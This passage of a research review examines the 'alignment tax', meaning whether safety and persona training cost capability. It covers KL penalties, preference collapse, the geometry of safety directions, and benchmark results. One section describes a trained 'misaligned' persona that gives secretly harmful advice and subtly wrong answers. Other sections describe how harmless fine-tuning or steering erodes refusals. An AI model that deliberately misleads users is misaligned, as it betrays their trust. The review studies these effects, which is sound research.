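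Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) offer a reason in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, which analyses training that maximises average reward alone. Each answer gets a push equal to its current probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. Suppose styles A and B have probabilities of 60% and 30% and both earn a reward of 1, while the nasty reply earns 0. The average reward is 0.9, so both styles have an advantage of 0.1, but A gets a push of 0.06 and B only 0.03. A's lead grows, and so does the difference between their pushes. The process slows as the nasty reply disappears, because every remaining answer then scores close to the average. A strong KL penalty would pull the two styles back towards their starting ratio, but a very weak one may do little to stop the drift.

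Another explanation is that the network may be unable to reach the ideal solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 1 for valid answers and 0 for invalid ones, where the ideal is the starting model with its invalid answers removed. Suppose a model has a thousand equally likely correct answers and an error rate of 1%, and its weights cannot be adjusted to remove only the errors. It could still avoid errors by always giving the same correct answer. This would raise the average reward by 0.01 and the KL divergence from the starting model by about 6.9 nats (10 bits). The objective favours that change once β exceeds about 690, and the common setting is 1,000. The paper's predicted link between weak KL penalties and collapse is qualitative, so the threshold in this example is not an estimate for real models.

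Training on ordinary chat requests can end long before any such collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real users' prompts with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The model's average reward rose from 10.94 to 14.80 with one and 15.56 with the other. The average number of distinct kinds of answer fell from 4.01 to 3.96 and 3.88, well within the margin of error of about 0.25. A score for variety of meaning fell more clearly, from 0.220 to about 0.19. The theory describes the distribution that training moves towards, so a developer who stops early may lose only a little variety.

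### Slight majorities and familiar phrasing

Raters disagree about good answers as well as bad ones. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 23% and 37% among trained labellers in two earlier projects. It uses the term "preference collapse" for cases where training almost erases a minority's preference. In its simplest example, 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A perfectly accurate reward model would score the first answer slightly higher, and a model trained only to maximise that reward would then give the first answer every time.

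A penalty reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In the usual mathematical model of preferences, a split of 51 to 49 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.04. If the starting model gives the two answers equal probability, training at β = 1 reproduces the split exactly. At β = 10 the majority's answer gets 60%, and at β = 100 it gets 98%. The same happens to style B in the worked example. Its reward of 0.9, against 1 for style A, would mean that 47.5% of raters preferred it to style A, but at β = 50 it almost disappears.

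Xiao and colleagues are more concerned with the starting model, which can cause preference collapse even at β = 1. Suppose earlier training has left it giving 99% probability to an answer that only 49% of raters prefer. The formula multiplies the model's odds by the raters' odds, so the trained model still gives that answer about 99% probability, even though a slight majority of raters prefer the alternative. Stopping early reduces the bias but can't eliminate it, because the training target itself is biased.

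*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* splits the penalty into a bonus for entropy, which favours variety, and a bonus for text to which the starting model already gives high probability. The second bonus passes on the starting model's biases, and Xiao and colleagues propose a remedy that largely drops it.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the starting model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suggest that differences in length may be responsible, since every additional token lowers an answer's probability. But these probabilities are for exact wordings. A long answer in favour of voting at sixteen may be far less probable than a short one against it, even if the model produces answers on each side equally often across thousands of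 wordings. The result shows that probability is split unevenly between individual texts, but it is weaker evidence of an uneven split between opinions.

Raters' preference for familiar text adds to the narrowing. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness score. The researchers used each answer's probability under a base model to estimate how typical its wording was, and found that more typical answers got higher helpfulness ratings. The estimated weight on typicality was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

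If this preference enters the reward with weight α, it breaks ties between equally good answers. The formula then raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + αβ, which exaggerates existing differences. For example, if styles A and B are equally good but start at odds of two to one, then with α = 0.1 the odds become four to one at β = 10 and 64 to one at β = 50. A perfect reward model would not prevent this, because it would reproduce the raters' preference.

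The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size is not. Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so their value of 0.57 can't be put directly into the exponent. Some of the effect may also not be bias, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and conventional wording is often easier to follow.

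### Knowing when to stop

A developer can't see the true probability of every mode, but can track reward, KL divergence, the rate of the bad mode and the spread among good answers during training. The best way to track them is to save checkpoints and test each one on the same held-out prompts.

Reward is the easiest measure to misread. In the worked example at β = 10, the average reward is still 0.0155 below the maximum. Nearly all of that shortfall comes from style B, and less than a thousandth comes from the nasty reply. After that, the reward can rise only if the model drops a style nobody objected to. A rising reward therefore justifies more training only while the bad mode is still shrinking. Scoring the answers with a second reward model not used in training also helps show whether they are really improving.

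Developers can use KL divergence as a warning of damage to skills outside the new task. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), who compared several kinds of SFT and reinforcement learning. The further a model had moved from its starting point on the new task's prompts, the more of its earlier skills it had lost (R² = 0.96). The developer therefore doesn't need to test every old skill at every checkpoint. SFT tended to move models further than reinforcement learning did, which the researchers attributed to SFT's use of outside examples, since reinforcement learning trains on answers the model already gives fairly often.

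Rare bad replies are hard to measure by sampling. If 3,000 sampled answers contain none, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, and confirming a rate like the one at β = 10 would take nearly half a million samples. Computing the probability that each checkpoint gives the replies on a fixed list of bad ones takes less computation. That covers only the wordings on the list, so the developer still needs to sample, including with prompts designed to provoke the bad mode.

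The spread should include only answers that are good enough, or a model that has started to produce gibberish will look varied. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents a training method that rewards variety, and its filter would also work for monitoring. For each prompt, a reward model scores five answers from the frozen starting model, and these scores set a minimum standard. The method rewards each answer that meets the standard according to how much its meaning differs from that of the most similar other answer. A cruder test is to ask the same open question many times and count the different replies. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B gave about 18 different answers.

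Counting different words isn't enough. In GX-Chen and colleagues' chat experiment, variety of wording increased during ordinary training while variety of meaning decreased.

Each training method also needs its own check. For DPO, the developer should log the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers separately, because the gap between them can widen while both fall. Lambert also advises reading samples to check that the model's output hasn't collapsed. For SFT, the developer can measure entropy at the end of each epoch to judge whether another pass through the same examples is likely to narrow the model further.

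Before training, the developer should set an acceptable rate for the bad mode, based on how much harm it does, and then stop at the first checkpoint safely below that rate. If the rate levels off above the limit while the spread keeps shrinking, the developer should stop rather than add pressure, and check how the reward model scores the remaining bad replies. If it scores them almost as highly as good ones, new comparisons that teach it the difference will help more than a larger β.

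## Whether theory says a cost is unavoidable

In terms of probabilities, a bad reply can be removed without losing anything else. In the worked example with styles A and B, deleting the nasty reply and rescaling the rest gives 67% and 33%, so the two good styles keep their two-to-one ratio. The KL divergence is 0.15 bits, less than at β = 5, where style B had already become less likely relative to style A. Answers to other prompts needn't change, so the sorcerer in a story could still sneer at his prisoner.

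Developers can't change the probability of one response in isolation, because the same weights produce the answers to every prompt. A change that removes contempt from ordinary chat may also affect how the model writes stories or does algebra. If narrowing necessarily damages a model, the damage must come from how skills share the network's weights and activations.

### Safety and capability as directions

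In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) treats a model's activations at one layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Moving the activations along one direction, the safety direction, makes the model safer. A capability such as algebra also has a direction, the one in which a small step improves its score fastest. Training shifts the activations by a distance of at most B, the budget. The budget stands in for the KL penalty, so a weaker penalty allows a longer shift. The safety gain ΔS is the part of the shift along the safety direction, and the capability change ΔC is the part along the capability direction.

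The trade-off depends on the angle α between the two directions. For a given change in capability, the largest possible safety gain is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

Both directions lie in a single plane. Movement out of that plane affects neither safety nor capability, so the best shifts stay in the plane and have length B. Each point on the curve, which Young calls the Pareto frontier, corresponds to a shift in a different direction.

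At 120°, safety and capability pull partly against each other:

| Capability change | Largest possible safety gain |
|---|---|
| +0.50 B | 0.50 B |
| 0 | 0.87 B |
| −0.10 B | 0.91 B |
| −0.25 B | 0.96 B |
| −0.50 B | 1.00 B |

Even here, training can reach 87% of the maximum safety with no loss of capability. Reaching the last 13% lowers capability by half the budget, and the loss gets steeper towards the end. Going from 87% to 91% lowers capability by a tenth of the budget, while going from 96% to 100% lowers it by a quarter. A developer could instead improve safety and capability by half the budget each. The loss is necessary only because the budget is fixed. With a budget 15% larger, training could reach the same maximum safety without losing capability, though loosening the KL penalty may reduce variety.

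Young also summarises the conflict with a tax rate, τ, which is the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies within the space spanned by the capability directions. If training holds every capability fixed, the most safety it can gain is B√(1 − τ). For a single capability, τ is cos² α, which is the same whether the cosine is positive or negative.

| Angle | Tax rate τ | Safety gain with capability fixed | Capability change at maximum safety |
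|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +1.00 B |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 B | +0.50 B |
| 90° | 0 | 1.00 B | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 B | −0.50 B |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −1.00 B |

The tax rate therefore doesn't show whether safety and capability conflict or improve together. It is the same at 60° and 120°, although the safest model gains capability at 60° and loses it at 120°. Under the paper's definitions, the formula at 0° reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together, and the unavoidable loss occurs at 180°. Young nevertheless calls the trade-off at 0° "linear and unavoidable" and says that with a tax rate of 1, any safety gain requires a loss of capability. Elsewhere the paper calls the beneficial case a "negative tax", but a developer who measured only the tax rate might expect a loss and get a gain.

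Each capability has its own angle to safety, so the theory predicts uneven damage. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that DPO had no detectable effect on one task and catastrophically damaged another, but it didn't measure angles. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a set of stress tests for steering, comes closer to testing the idea. In one case study, the difference in capability loss between two steering methods was consistent with how much each overlapped with capability directions. In another, steering failed under stress even though its direction stayed consistent, and the researchers call such diagnostics "informative but not decisive".

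Young also argues that protecting a capability can ease a conflict between two safety aims. Suppose the directions for helpfulness and harmlessness are at right angles, and reasoning overlaps with them by 0.6 and −0.6. With no constraint, training can improve both aims by 0.71 B at once, which is 71% of what either could gain alone. If training must hold reasoning fixed, both aims can still improve by 0.71 B, but neither can gain more than 0.80 B alone, so the percentage rises to 88%. It rises only because the most each aim can gain alone has fallen. A constraint removes options, so it can't raise the best achievable result. The example is still encouraging, because protecting reasoning didn't reduce how much both aims could improve together.

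### What might change as models grow

Young splits the tax rate into a part that shrinks as models grow and a part that doesn't. The shrinking part arises because networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so even unrelated features must overlap slightly. If their directions are random, the squared overlap between two of them averages 1 ÷ d, where d is the number of dimensions. For example, 100 capabilities unrelated to safety would add about 0.024 to the tax rate of a model with 4,096 dimensions, but only 0.006 with 16,384. This part wouldn't shrink if the number of capabilities grew as fast as the number of dimensions.

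The permanent part comes from the tasks. Young's example is persuasive writing, which requires modelling the reader's beliefs, choosing a framing that will move the reader and anticipating objections. Manipulation takes the same skills, so making the model larger would not separate the two.

This split is a prediction, and Young reports no measurements of it. Young proposes testing it by plotting each task's tax rate against model size to see whether the rate keeps falling or levels off. Real networks learn structured features, so the rate of 1 ÷ d could be wrong even if both kinds of tax exist. The permanent part is also a sum of squares, so a tax rate that levels off could reflect a lasting benefit.

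### Why strong steering costs more

Young's geometry describes only the immediate effect of a small step, so it predicts no loss of capability when safety and capability are at right angles. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) shows how a loss can still arise as the change gets larger. It defines alignment as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so alignment runs from −1 to 1. Helpfulness is the probability of answering a question correctly.

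Their first theorem assumes that the steering vector raises the score of every aligned answer relative to every misaligned one, by at least a fixed margin per unit of steering. Then, for a vector of size r,

alignment ≥ tanh(k × r + arctanh(alignment without steering))

Here k combines the margin with how strongly the model responds to the vector. (The proof in the appendix gives half the k of the main text, which doesn't change the curve's shape.) The tanh function is an S-shaped curve, nearly straight in the middle and levelling off at 1. Alignment is therefore guaranteed to grow at least roughly linearly at first, unless the model starts out almost wholly misaligned. Each unit of steering multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least exp(2k), much as raising β in RLHF multiplies the odds of a better-scoring answer.

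The second theorem concerns questions unrelated to the steering, such as one about medical genetics. It assumes that the vector shifts the scores of right and wrong answers at random. Probabilities depend exponentially on scores, so the wrong answers that go up gain more than the others lose. Suppose two equally likely wrong answers each have a weight of 1. If their scores move by +0.5 and −0.5, their combined weight rises from 2 to 2.26. If the scores move twice as far, it rises to 3.09, so the increase is about four times as large. The correct answer's share shrinks accordingly:

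helpfulness ≤ p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × a × (1 + c × r²))

Here p is the helpfulness without steering, c reflects the size of the random shifts, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that loosens the limit. For small vectors, the loss of helpfulness is proportional to r². Halving the vector would then halve the gain in alignment but cut the loss to a quarter, which is why Wolf and colleagues think small interventions reduce helpfulness only a little.

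The theorem doesn't quite prove that, because it gives a ceiling on helpfulness but no floor. The ceiling is also loose. In the paper's results a is at most 0.5, so a model that answers correctly 60% of the time starts with a ceiling of at least 75%. The ceiling doesn't force a loss until c × r² exceeds 1. It also applies to only some questions, about 80% of them if the model is choosing among ten answers. The theorem shows that strong steering must do harm under its assumptions, but the evidence that weak steering does little harm comes from experiments.

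In their experiments, Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B, a base model, away from racism and from complying with harmful requests, and steered its chat version towards both. They derived each steering vector from 128 pairs of contrasting texts. As they varied the steering strength, alignment followed the predicted S-curve. Helpfulness on multiple-choice questions about law, genetics and computer science was highest near zero steering and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction, as did the chat model's programming scores. A strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the balance between aligned and misaligned answers, and the researchers describe the accompanying loss of helpfulness as "not too great". With very strong steering, the models' answers were no better than guesses.

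The shapes of the curves fit the theory better than the numerical values do. The researchers got k values of 0.5 to 3 by fitting the alignment curves, but only 0.1 to 0.4 by measuring the models' internal changes directly. On harmful instructions, the model always chose its most probable token, so its response to each instruction switched abruptly between refusal and compliance. The smooth line came from averaging over 100 instructions for which the switch happened at different strengths.

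Wolf and colleagues don't extend the quadratic loss of helpfulness to persona training. Steering takes one large step in a single direction, while fine-tuning takes many small steps that can improve several behaviours at once. Fine-tuning doesn't have to add the same random noise, which they consider an advantage for keeping a model helpful.

### Whether safety has directions of its own

Both theories assume that safety corresponds to a single direction in the model's activations. Young acknowledges that the angles would miss part of the trade-off if the network encoded safety in a more complicated way. The frontier also holds only near the starting model and for the average input, so it doesn't cover jailbreaks. Directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent either. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing one refusal direction changed how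 strongly a model represented another at right angles to it.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge. For five Llama and Qwen models, the researchers subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned version's to find the directions that alignment changed most. They then trained the aligned models on maths problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. If the directions were specific to safety, keeping them should have mattered for the harmful training but not for the maths.

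Keeping the alignment directions of an update, rather than random ones, raised both maths and harmfulness scores. With half the directions kept, Qwen-2.5 1.5B scored 55% in maths, against 53% with random directions. After harmful training, its harmfulness score was 1.92 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 1.74 to 1.78 with random directions. When the researchers trained on a mixture that was one-fifth harmful and removed the alignment directions from the update, harmfulness and maths scores fell together. The update from harmful training also overlapped more with the update from maths training than with the one from alignment.

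This overlap is a problem for methods that try to protect safety by confining later training to supposedly harmless directions. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that one such method, SafeLoRA, made Llama models safer but consistently less capable. The overlap measure, like Young's tax rate, is a square, so it is the same whether two kinds of training push the same way or opposite ways along the directions they share. A high overlap therefore doesn't establish that safety and capability are opposed.

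Ponkshe and colleagues also limit their claim. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, and the added "Linearly" allows for a curved or otherwise complicated separation. They accept that a single direction can control refusal in a particular model, but they dispute that such directions form a stable part of the network used only for safety.

A finer division may also work better. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) found that the conflict varied between attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Safety training on the heads rated as risky left a Mistral model scoring 28% on MMLU, close to guessing. Much of that loss was avoidable, since the model scored 51% when the researchers trained the same kind of heads but removed the conflicting part of each update.

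### Whether right angles last

Training a model on a skill may eventually affect its safety, even if the updates start at right angles to the weight directions that safety depends on. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, analyse a safety-trained model that is then fine-tuned on something harmless, such as maths. They assume that safety depends on a few sensitive directions in the weights, that the first maths updates avoid these directions, and that later updates turn towards them as the weights change.

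Under these conditions, the distance moved along the sensitive directions grows at least with the square of training time, and the damage to safety grows with the square of that distance. Early in training, the damage therefore grows with at least the fourth power of time. At exactly that rate, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by sixteen. This could explain why safety sometimes seems to fail suddenly. Methods that work out the safe directions only once, before training, may therefore stop protecting the model. The same problem could affect null-space training, which keeps safety updates at right angles to capabilities.

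Springer and colleagues call the degradation "structurally inevitable", but that is true only if their conditions hold. Their experiments confirmed that safety depends on relatively few directions. They did not test the fourth-power law or measure the bending, which would have taken too much computing power. The damage also varied widely. Fully fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B on 100 maths problems raised its harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42 out of 5, while the same data raised Llama-3.2-3B's score only from 1.11 to 1.38. A score for how far each update overlapped with the sensitive directions mostly separated dangerous data from safe data after full fine-tuning, but did not clearly separate them for LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

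Their theory is also about harmless training that erodes safety, which is the reverse of the alignment tax. The same mathematics might apply if safety training bent towards the directions the model relies on for algebra, but they did not test that. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives limits for fine-tuning that also depend on circumstances, including how similar the safety and task data are. The model may also retain some of the safety it appears to lose. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning left the model's internal representation of safety in place but disrupted the link between that representation and refusal.

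Theory doesn't show that a safer persona must be less capable. In Young's model, every safety gain requires a loss only if safety points exactly opposite to a capability or to some blend of several, and nobody has shown this for algebra or programming. Theory doesn't rule out a loss either, because training can fall well short of the frontier. A drop in one model's test scores could come from a real conflict between safety and capability or from a crude training method. If another method makes the same model equally safe without the drop, the loss was avoidable.

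## Capability and usefulness: what benchmark tests show

Fine-tuning a model on safety data sometimes reduces its general performance. One reasoning model lost almost half its average score after ten minutes of safety training, while other models have lost nothing or even gained. Some of that variation is real, and some of it comes from how researchers ran the tests. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that "inevitably" follows such fine-tuning, but there is no theoretical reason to expect a loss every time.

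### A fair test

Researchers measuring the alignment tax have to choose a starting point. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) starts from the pre-trained model, so its figure includes anything lost during SFT. Researchers who start after SFT miss that loss. For a fair test, researchers compare a checkpoint with a model trained directly from it and say which checkpoint they used.

It also needs a control, because any further training can make a model forget things, whatever the data. The tester should train another copy of the same checkpoint for just as long on neutral data, such as ordinary helpful conversations. If both copies get ten points worse at algebra, the safety data didn't cause the drop. Few studies do this, though Jagadeesh and colleagues came close with their two equally trained models at OpenAI.

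A fair comparison of capability loss also requires that the methods make the model equally safe, since a method that barely changes the model will barely reduce its capability. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes measuring the capability a model loses when a method brings it to a fixed safety target.

The prompt format should stay the same, or at least suit both models. If a base model does badly on a chat-style question only because of the format, training will seem to have taught it the subject. The tests should cover several kinds of task, because an average can hide a large loss on one of them.

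Finally, the scores need error bars. AIME 2024, a maths competition that researchers often use as a test, has 30 questions. A model that gets 40% of them right has a standard error of about nine points, so a change of two or three answers means little. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions, the standard error is only about one point. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

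The way the tax is defined can make noise look like a loss. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts any gain as a tax of zero. If someone applied that rule to each test separately, a model that gained three points on one test and lost three on another would have an average tax of 1.5 points, even though its average score had not changed.

### Early results, from InstructGPT to Lin et al.

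OpenAI found an alignment tax in InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that it trained with RLHF in 2022. The models got worse at reading comprehension (on the SQuAD and DROP tests), at choosing a sensible ending for a passage (HellaSwag) and at translating French into English. OpenAI greatly reduced these losses by mixing some pre-training text into the reinforcement learning, with little effect on how much raters liked the answers.

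Although InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on academic tests, the raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Academic tests alone would have missed how much more useful the model had become to customers.

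A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that RLHF made small models worse on a wide range of tests. The larger models, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, improved on questions asked without examples and did about as well as before on questions that came with a few.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base model with the finished one on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The average was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it. Individual exams moved much more:

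| Exam | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| US chemistry olympiad, local round (2022) | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| MKSAP (medicine) | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| SAT Writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |

Some of this movement is probably chance, since ten points on a 40-question paper is only four answers. The flat average is still good evidence that RLHF did no broad damage to GPT-4's knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about anything a multiple-choice exam can't test. OpenAI left out the free-response questions because RLHF had made the model better at following instructions, which would have made the comparison uneven.

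In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked capability losses during training. They started with OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model that had already been through SFT. In each round, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and they trained it on the answer with the highest reward. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. Someone who compared only the starting and final models could therefore have found either a gain or a loss in common sense, depending on when training stopped.

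Every remedy tested also lowered the reward somewhat, but averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave the best compromise. These results show a trade-off in a small model trained this way. The two largest models in the 2022 study and GPT-4 didn't show the same general decline.

### The "safety tax" in reasoning models

The question came up again with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of three such models, all built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, on 1,000 safety examples for five epochs. They used two datasets, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a flat refusal, while SafeChain has long chains of thought.

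The table gives scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the share of 1,000 risky prompts that led to an answer an automatic moderator judged harmful.

| Model | Safety data | GPQA | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | none | 58.59% | 60.4% |
| | DirectRefusal | 35.35% | 0.8% |
| | SafeChain | 51.52% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | none | 55.56% | 50.7% |
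| | DirectRefusal | 40.40% | 6.3% |
| | SafeChain | 54.55% | 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | none | 49.49% | 29.5% |
| | DirectRefusal | 34.85% | 1.2% |
| | SafeChain | 41.41% | 30.5% |

Across GPQA and two maths tests, the average for s1.1-32B fell from 63.40% to 32.49% after training on the thousand refusals in DirectRefusal, and to 56.31% after training on SafeChain. The original Qwen model averaged 40.76% before it was trained to reason at length, so the model trained on DirectRefusal scored lower than it had before its reasoning training.

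Huang and colleagues' figures suggest that the trade-off between safety and capability is avoidable, although they conclude that it seems unavoidable, at least when safety training follows reasoning training. LIMO-32B lost eight points on GPQA after training on SafeChain and became no safer, so a gain in safety can't explain the loss. DeepSeek's model answered only two fewer of the 198 questions correctly after training on the same data. Huang and colleagues suspected that this was because another DeepSeek model had written SafeChain, so the examples were closer to how DeepSeek's model already wrote. The experiments had no neutral control or error bars, but the losses from DirectRefusal are far too large to be due to chance.

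Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that suspicion in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had s1.1-7B, the model they were about to train, rewrite the safety examples in its own words. If a rewrite rambled or commented on the task, they used the original example instead. They then trained the model with the same settings as before. The model had averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests before any safety training.

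| Safety data | Average after training on original wording | After training on the model's own wording |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% |

R1-ACT gives the clearest comparison because the average safety score was 98.4% with either wording, while reasoning was twice as accurate with the model's own wording. With DirectRefusal, safety fell from 99.5% to 96.3% when the model's own wording was used, so a small part of the reasoning gain there may come from weaker safety training. Another run combined the rewritten DirectRefusal data with low-rank training and scored 59.2% on reasoning and 98.7% on safety, so most of the loss in reasoning was avoidable.

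Rewording the examples isn't a neutral control, but it separates what they teach from how they are worded. The reworded examples still teach refusal, but much of the damage disappears. This fits the link that Shenfeld and colleagues found between forgetting and distance from the starting model. DirectRefusal also teaches a model to stop reasoning after a sentence or so, which may contribute to the damage on maths tests.

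Before safety training, the reasoning model s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 57.4%. s1.1-7B was far better at maths, so it had probably not forgotten that much general knowledge. Xie and colleagues capped thoughts and answers at 5,000 tokens, and the cap or the answer format may have lowered some of its scores.

Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of imitation, rewarding models for reasoning about whether a request was harmful. They also mixed in maths and coding problems and projected out the part of each safety update that conflicted with reasoning. The averages below are for five tests of maths, coding and knowledge, and for a separate set of safety tests.

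| Model | Capability before | Capability after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.94 | 47.39 | 30.98 | 82.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.50 | 64.82 | 44.03 | 92.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 73.35 | 73.84 | 65.80 | 94.28 |

These results show large gains in safety with small changes in capability, but they don't quite support the claim that the method eliminates the safety tax. The 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.76 to 33.73, a drop that isn't apparent from the average. The extra maths and coding training may also have offset some of the damage. A fair control would have had the same extra training without the safety data.

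### Giving a model a new character

Character training is closer than safety training to what people mean by narrowing a model to one persona, because it changes how the model talks to everyone, while safety training mostly teaches it what to refuse. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of the method and used it to give 11 personas to each of three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The personas included a sarcastic assistant, a poetic one, a sycophant and a saboteur.

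They began by writing about ten first-person statements for each persona, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts while following these statements, and the small model answered the same prompts without them. They then used DPO to train the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. Next, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its new character, such as a biography of itself, and 2,000 conversations in which it played both sides. They finished by training it on this material with SFT. The DPO and SFT stages both trained only small sets of added weights.

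Maiya and colleagues ran capability tests on three of the 11 personas. "Flourishing" cares about what is good for humanity, "loving" is gentle and supportive, and "misaligned" gives advice that is secretly harmful.

| Model and persona | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 45.9 | 72.6 | 60.8 | 59.2 | 67.4 |
| Llama, flourishing | 42.9 | 71.5 | 59.2 | 56.0 | 64.1 |
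| Llama, loving | 45.4 | 71.6 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama, misaligned | 34.1 | 68.8 | 56.7 | 41.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen, original | 54.7 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 59.0 | 74.1 |
| Qwen, flourishing | 47.9 | 70.2 | 60.4 | 61.3 | 74.2 |
| Qwen, loving | 47.4 | 70.0 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen, misaligned | 35.6 | 67.2 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 73.5 |
| Gemma, original | 43.9 | 61.2 | 50.1 | 59.0 | 60.6 |
| Gemma, flourishing | 44.5 | 62.7 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 59.5 |
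| Gemma, loving | 46.6 | 64.6 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma, misaligned | 35.8 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 49.3 | 56.8 |

Training Llama on the misaligned persona clearly lowered its scores, by 13.5 points on MMLU and 17.3 points on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The persona may be working as intended, because its constitution includes instructions to mislead people and its training examples include subtly wrong answers. We can't tell from the scores whether the model has forgotten the science or learned to play a character who gets it wrong.

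Maiya and colleagues report no other notable changes, which slightly understates the losses. With both kindly personas, Qwen lost about seven points on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods. The standard errors are about 1.2 points, so this is unlikely to be chance. Llama scored lower on all five tests with both kindly personas, usually by one to three points. Most of those drops are too small to be convincing alone, and the standard error on MMLU is over three points, so the experiment couldn't have detected a modest loss of general knowledge.

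Some scores also rose. Qwen gained more than ten points with both kindly personas on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. It also gained almost eight points with the saboteur persona, so good character is unlikely to explain the improvement. The training may have changed how the model handles the test's format.

This is reasonable evidence that a small model can take on a new personality without losing much knowledge or common sense. But all three models were already assistants, so the experiment measures only what a model loses when one persona replaces another. Any damage from making them assistants is already in the baseline. The tests also left out maths, programming and long tasks, the areas where reasoning models had lost most.

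Changing the pre-training data may also do little harm to capability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to a model's ordinary training mix to improve its behaviour from the start, and the effect on general capabilities appears to be marginal.

### Uneven losses from the same training

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* reports that Qwen's school maths scores fell far more than Llama's after the same kind of training. The scores at intermediate strengths show how early the two models diverged.

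| Alignment strength | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.22 | 71.39 | 57.01 | 59.78 |
| 0.5 | 77.75 | 70.80 | 60.05 | 59.80 |
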